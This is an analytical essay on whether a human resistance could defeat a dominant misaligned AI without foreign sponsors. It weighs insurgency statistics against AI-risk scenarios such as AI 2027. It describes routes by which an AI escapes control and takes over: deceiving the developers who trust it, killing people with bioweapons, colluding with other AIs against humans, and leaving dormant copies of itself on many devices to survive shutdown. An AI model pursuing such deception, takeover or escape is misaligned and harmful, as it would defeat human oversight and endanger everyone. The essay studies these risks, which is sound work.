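In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could defeat people without being more intelligent than them. He estimated that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year, over 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces. The copies could earn money, recruit human allies and develop weapons. The estimate relies on older assumptions about the cost of training and running AI, but the argument depends only on there being very many copies.

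*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, describes a possible AI takeover. The leading American AI company and the US government come to trust AI systems that are secretly misaligned, and an AI called Consensus-1 eventually controls the world. In 2030 it kills most people with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. This is close to the hypothetical here, except that resistance hardly has time to begin.

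Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, discuss AI dominance in terms of international relations. Scholars in that field call relations between states anarchic because no government stands above them. A state with a decisive lead in AI could end this anarchy by dominating the rest. If a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, escaped human control, it "might itself become the hierarch", though Rendall et al. do not think this is bound to happen.

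Experts disagree greatly about how likely humans are to lose control of AI, and some find it implausible, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed tests for the properties that could let an AI escape control, and rated the scenario only weakly plausible on current evidence. The review attributes this rating to immature testing methods and does not conclude that the risk is low. Neither publication estimates how a resistance would fare after humans lost control.

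### What each explanation implies

If foreign support causes victory, the resistance would lack something it needs. It would have no source of weapons beyond the enemy's reach, no refuge across a border and nobody to replace its losses, as China and the Soviet Union replaced North Vietnam's after 1972. Record's exception for rebels who fight very weak governments would not apply to an AI that ran the world's strongest armies. Castro's rebels and the Tigrayans won with little or no foreign help, but their opponents had recently lost foreign sponsors, and a dominant AI would not depend on one.

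If sponsors choose capable rebels, the groups they passed over lost partly because they were weak, so those groups' record understates what a strong group could do alone. RAND found a win rate of 48% for state-supported rebels and 6% for wholly unsupported ones. The size of the understatement depends on how much of this 42-point gap reflects the effect of support, sponsors' preference for better rebels, and sponsors' reluctance to confront strong governments.

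The table shows four hypothetical ways to divide the gap among these sources. The last column gives the win rate for a group that is as capable as the typical supported group but has no sponsor and fights the governments that unsupported rebels fought. The calculation assumes that the three parts of the gap can be added together.

| Main source of the gap | Effect of support | Sponsors chose better rebels | Sponsors avoided strong governments | Win rate for a good group with no sponsor |
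|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 42 points | 0 | 0 | 6% |
| A mixture | 20 points | 12 points | 10 points | 18% |
| Quality of the rebels | 0 | 42 points | 0 | 48% |
| Strength of the governments | 0 | 0 | 42 points | 6% |

In the mixed case, a good group would win three times as often as the record of unsupported rebels suggests. But the rebels in these wars fought ordinary states, and a dominant AI would be much stronger. In the Dupuy Institute's data, heavily outnumbered insurgents nearly always lost. Correcting for the quality of past rebels raises the forecast, but correcting for the strength of the opponent lowers it, probably by more if the AI really is dominant. There are no data on the size of either correction for such a war.

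The last row covers the possibility that strong incumbents deter sponsors. If so, the lack of a sponsor is a sign of the incumbent's dominance as well as a disadvantage in itself. But past rebels also lacked sponsors for many other reasons, such as an unpopular ideology or a remote location, so some of them fought fairly weak governments. Even 6% could therefore be too high for a resistance whose enemy had subdued every possible sponsor.

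If foreign support mainly prolongs wars, a resistance without it loses time more than it loses a chance of victory. Salehyan found that wars are much shorter when rebels have no foreign bases, so a resistance with no refuge abroad might end sooner. No foreign state would be left to change its policy, which is one of the usual ways a war turns in rebels' favor. The AI would have to weaken for some other reason, such as a technical failure or a conflict among AI systems.

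### When nobody could help

Many foreign states could have sponsored the unsupported groups in the historical data, such as Shining Path in Peru and the Maoists in Nepal. Either no state wanted to, or the groups preferred to do without. The lack of support is therefore some evidence about the groups themselves.

Under a dominant AI, even the best-organized movement would have no foreign sponsor, so the lack of one would not be evidence about its leaders, discipline or popularity. This is a good reason not to assume that a human resistance would be as weak as the rebels whom sponsors ignored. The situation resembles a natural experiment, but a flawed one, because the AI's conquest of the sponsors' countries would also make the rebels' opponent far stronger.

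Outside powers can also help rebels without sponsoring them. A government fighting an insurgency usually has to keep some of its army ready for foreign enemies, and it may hold back from destroying whole towns because another state might impose sanctions or intervene. Even rebels coded as having no outside support benefited from these limits, but a human resistance would not, because the AI could use all its forces against it and would have no foreign reaction to fear. In this respect, the record of unsupported rebels is too favorable a guide to the resistance's chances.

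The partisans who fought Soviet rule in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania after the Second World War came closer to this position than most insurgents. No state was willing to fight the Soviet Union to free them, and they lost. But the United States and its allies still existed, and the Soviet Union had to keep large forces in Europe to face them. So even this case doesn't show what happens to a resistance when no outside power exists.

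### Why past wars are a poor guide

Statistical control would require cases of strong groups that fought a dominant incumbent with no possible sponsor, and there are none. By Grauer and Tierney's count, most recent rebel groups received foreign aid, and the rest could at least hope for it. No incumbent in any of the datasets controlled all the major powers. A regression could still produce an estimate for such a war, but the estimate would come from the model's assumptions.

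Chance alone makes the forecast very imprecise. Only one of RAND's 17 unsupported groups won. If those groups were a fair sample of groups fighting wars like this one, that result would be compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 29%. They are not a fair sample, so the real uncertainty is greater.

Past incumbents and their allies were also human governments, which often gave up before they were beaten, as Egypt did in Yemen and the United States did in South Vietnam. They depended on soldiers and taxpayers who could refuse to fight or pay, and most had foreign rivals to worry about. An AI with an army of robots would not face desertion or elections. It might still give up a war that took resources it could use better elsewhere, but nobody knows which losses would matter to it.

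An AI might also show less restraint. Goldstein argues that enemies can agree to limit a war when each has similar things to protect, such as cities, civilians and prisoners. An AI might have none of these, so insurgents could not win restraint by promising to spare its civilians. Goldstein adds that models of strategic conflict stop being useful when one side is overwhelmingly powerful, because that side loses almost nothing by fighting. Theories of war, including those about insurgents, might therefore not apply to a truly dominant AI.

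An AI could have weaknesses that a human government does not. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI would need to operate at global scale: data centers, communication networks, robots, factories and electric power. Unlike an AI, a human army can fight for a while without electricity. Sabotage does not always take much foreign help. UNITA, for example, cut an international railway when it had only a few Chinese weapons. An AI that understood its dependence on infrastructure would guard it closely and keep spare copies of itself, so the weakness would be greatest early on.

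### If most of humanity resisted

Most insurgents are a small part of one country's population, while nearly everyone might have reason to oppose a hostile AI. A resistance that included most of humanity might already have the people, factories and land that a sponsor would provide. In that case, its lack of a sponsor would matter much less than the historical comparison suggests.

Karnofsky's several hundred million AI copies would equal only about 5–10% of the world's working-age population, so people would outnumber them at first. But the copies could earn money to buy more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, and Karnofsky thinks their numbers could soon reach billions. How many people they could defeat would depend on how many weapons and robots they controlled. In the hypothetical, they already control the leading states' forces, so humans' greater numbers are less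 of an advantage than they seem.

Popular opposition would also have to become organized resistance. People might not agree that the AI was hostile, especially if it had given them cheap goods and medical treatment. Others might work for it out of fear or in return for a promise of better treatment. Most governments that defeat insurgencies do it partly with local help, and an AI could recruit informers too. A resistance of billions is possible in principle, but the hypothetical doesn't explain how people with a motive to resist would organize.

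People could also refuse to work. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models an AI that is strong enough to take whatever people make. It can't take goods that do not exist yet, so people produce only what they need to live on until the AI pays them in advance for more. It will pay if:

*b* ≥ *I* ÷ *E*

Here *E* is the value to the AI of trading with people, *I* is the value to it of ignoring them, and *b* is how much it values a later benefit compared with an immediate one. If trade is worth 10 and ignoring people is worth 6, the AI will pay as long as *b* is at least 0.6. If robots can supply the same goods so cheaply that trade is worth only 5, *b* would have to be at least 1.2. Since *b* cannot exceed 1, no AI will pay, however patient it is.

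Thompson thinks even an AI better than people at everything might buy their work, because its own computing power would have more valuable uses. But people also need land, food and energy, which the AI might prefer to use itself. In the hypothetical, the AI also controls much of the industry that people would need to survive a strike. Refusing to work is therefore a stronger threat early on, while the AI still depends on human labor. If the threat succeeds, people get better terms from the AI but do not necessarily regain control.

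### If some states remained independent

An AI might conquer the leading states but not the rest. Any state that remained independent could then sponsor the resistance, and the war would look more like the ones in the historical data. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, argued in July 2025 that *AI 2027* underestimates how well the rest of the world could defend itself. He reasoned that if AI progress were fast enough to make Consensus-1, the dominant AI in that scenario, so destructive, other people would have much better technology too.

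Buterin estimates that better ventilation could reduce the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, rapid testing and isolation by 3, and stronger immune defenses by 1.5. Together these would reduce it by a factor of 18, enough to stop any existing airborne disease. An AI that expected its attack to fail even partly might not try it. Buterin says that for such defenses to save more than a few enthusiasts, local authorities outside the AI's control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to disable everyone's computers at once, and it must not persuade people that defense is unnecessary.

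Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepts that these defenses might prevent a single decisive strike, but doubts that they would stop Consensus-1 from winning the war. Even with secure power grids and computer networks, a country like France would have to defeat an army of robots and drones from American and Chinese factories. In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden points out that Buterin's first condition might divide the AI's military power, because different AI systems could run different forces. Finnveden still doubts that local police forces could match a national army, and worries that separate AI systems might join together against people.

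They also disagreed about how large a lead the AI would need. Kokotajlo thought defenders whose own AI was six months behind would probably lose. Tom Davidson replied that six months might matter little if building factories and weapons took years. The history of insurgency cannot settle this, but it suggests that Buterin's defenders could help a resistance without matching the AI everywhere. The Taliban recovered in Pakistan even though Pakistan could not have defeated the United States. This was possible largely because the United States chose not to invade Pakistan, and an AI might not make the same choice.

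Nuclear weapons could make such an invasion too dangerous. James Fearon, co-author of *Civil War Termination*, argues in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that advanced AI is unlikely to help a state take much territory from a nuclear-armed one. Even with swarms of AI-controlled drones, the invader would risk losing some of its cities. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state could remain independent and perhaps shelter a resistance.

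Fearon is writing about human governments that use AI, which care about their cities. A misaligned AI might not, although it would still need the data centers and power stations in or near them. Others think AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects a lead in superintelligence to be decisive even against nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think humans may be no better able to judge this than gorillas would be to predict how people might defeat them.

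Independent states might also sponsor the AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a suggestion by the researcher Lukas Gloor that an escaped AI could send copies of itself to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. Other states might refuse to help the resistance because they feared retaliation. Partial dominance makes foreign help possible, but a state fighting for its own survival may have little to spare.

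### If a rival AI became the sponsor

A second powerful AI could take the place of a foreign state. If it were competing with the first for resources, it might arm people to weaken its rival. States have often sponsored rebels for the same reason.

Finnveden thinks several misaligned superintelligences would more likely cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. GideonF, another participant in the discussion, objected that one of three AI systems might get a third of the world's resources by joining the other two, but 80% by helping people defeat them. Davidson added that people could make more credible promises than AI systems that were already breaking the law, because people could use courts and other institutions they intended to keep.

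But people would have to deliver the 80%, and Finnveden doubts that they would credibly offer so much. Thane Ruthenis argued that any such deal would be worthless because people could not enforce it, and the AI would betray them once it no longer needed them. These are judgments about systems that do not exist, and the history of sponsorship partly supports both sides. States have often armed their rivals' rebels, but they have also often abandoned the rebels they sponsored, as Iran abandoned the Iraqi Kurds.

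A rival AI could help people without giving them any weapons. Thompson considers a world in which each AI controls one area and people can move between them. An AI that takes everything gets a large gain once, but people then leave and it gets little afterwards. Suppose taking everything is worth 10 now and 2 in every later year, while taking a moderate share is worth 6 every year. The AI will take the moderate share if:

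*d* × (10 − 2) ≥ 10 − 6

Here *d* is how much the AI values next year's gains compared with this year's. The AI will show restraint if *d* is at least 0.5. The rival's territory works like a sanctuary across a border, and the option to leave protects even those who stay. The protection disappears if the AI systems agree to stop people moving between them, or if one becomes much stronger than the rest.

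The poor record of unsupported rebels would be less relevant to a resistance sponsored by another AI. But that AI, like many state sponsors, might prefer its clients to stay dependent. Even if it wanted the dominant AI defeated, it would have little reason to hand power to people afterwards, so the resistance could help win and then be ruled by its sponsor.

### Surviving and winning

A resistance could survive for a long time without a sponsor by hiding in mountains or underground, or by living in places the AI had no use for. Viliam, another participant in the Buterin discussion, argued that such survivors still could not win, because they would need to build a stronger economy than the AI's without it noticing. The Yemeni royalists and the FARC also survived without taking power, but they faced governments willing to negotiate.

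Insurgents who survive longer usually have more chances to win. If a group has a 2% chance of winning each year and the government never defeats it, it has about a 33% chance of winning within 20 years. Goldstein expects AI systems to keep growing more powerful, which would lower a resistance group's chance of winning each year. If that chance started at 2% and halved every year, the group would have less than a 4% chance of ever winning, however long it survived. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why waiting may work much less well against an AI that is still improving than against a government that is losing the will to fight.

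An AI's growing power also makes a settlement harder. A government that signs a peace agreement usually expects to be about as strong next year as it is now, so it has some reason to honor the agreement. Goldstein argues that an AI whose power was rising could not credibly promise to respect a bargain, because it would soon be able to demand more. But Thompson suggests that an AI that profits from human work might accept limits on what it takes, since people produce more when they expect to keep some of it.

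People in Thompson's model can therefore survive under an AI that has no concern for their welfare. It taxes them as a far-sighted dictator would, leaving them enough to keep working. This is much better than extinction, but it would count as a victory for the AI by the standards used for insurgencies.

To win, the resistance would have to end the AI's attacks and then find any dormant copies, or keep the computers they needed switched off, with no outside power to supply it in the meantime. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI could leave such copies on many devices and return when people restored the power and the networks. Loyalists of a fallen human government can also hide, but they need time to recruit and train a new army, while an AI could copy itself as soon as it had enough computers.
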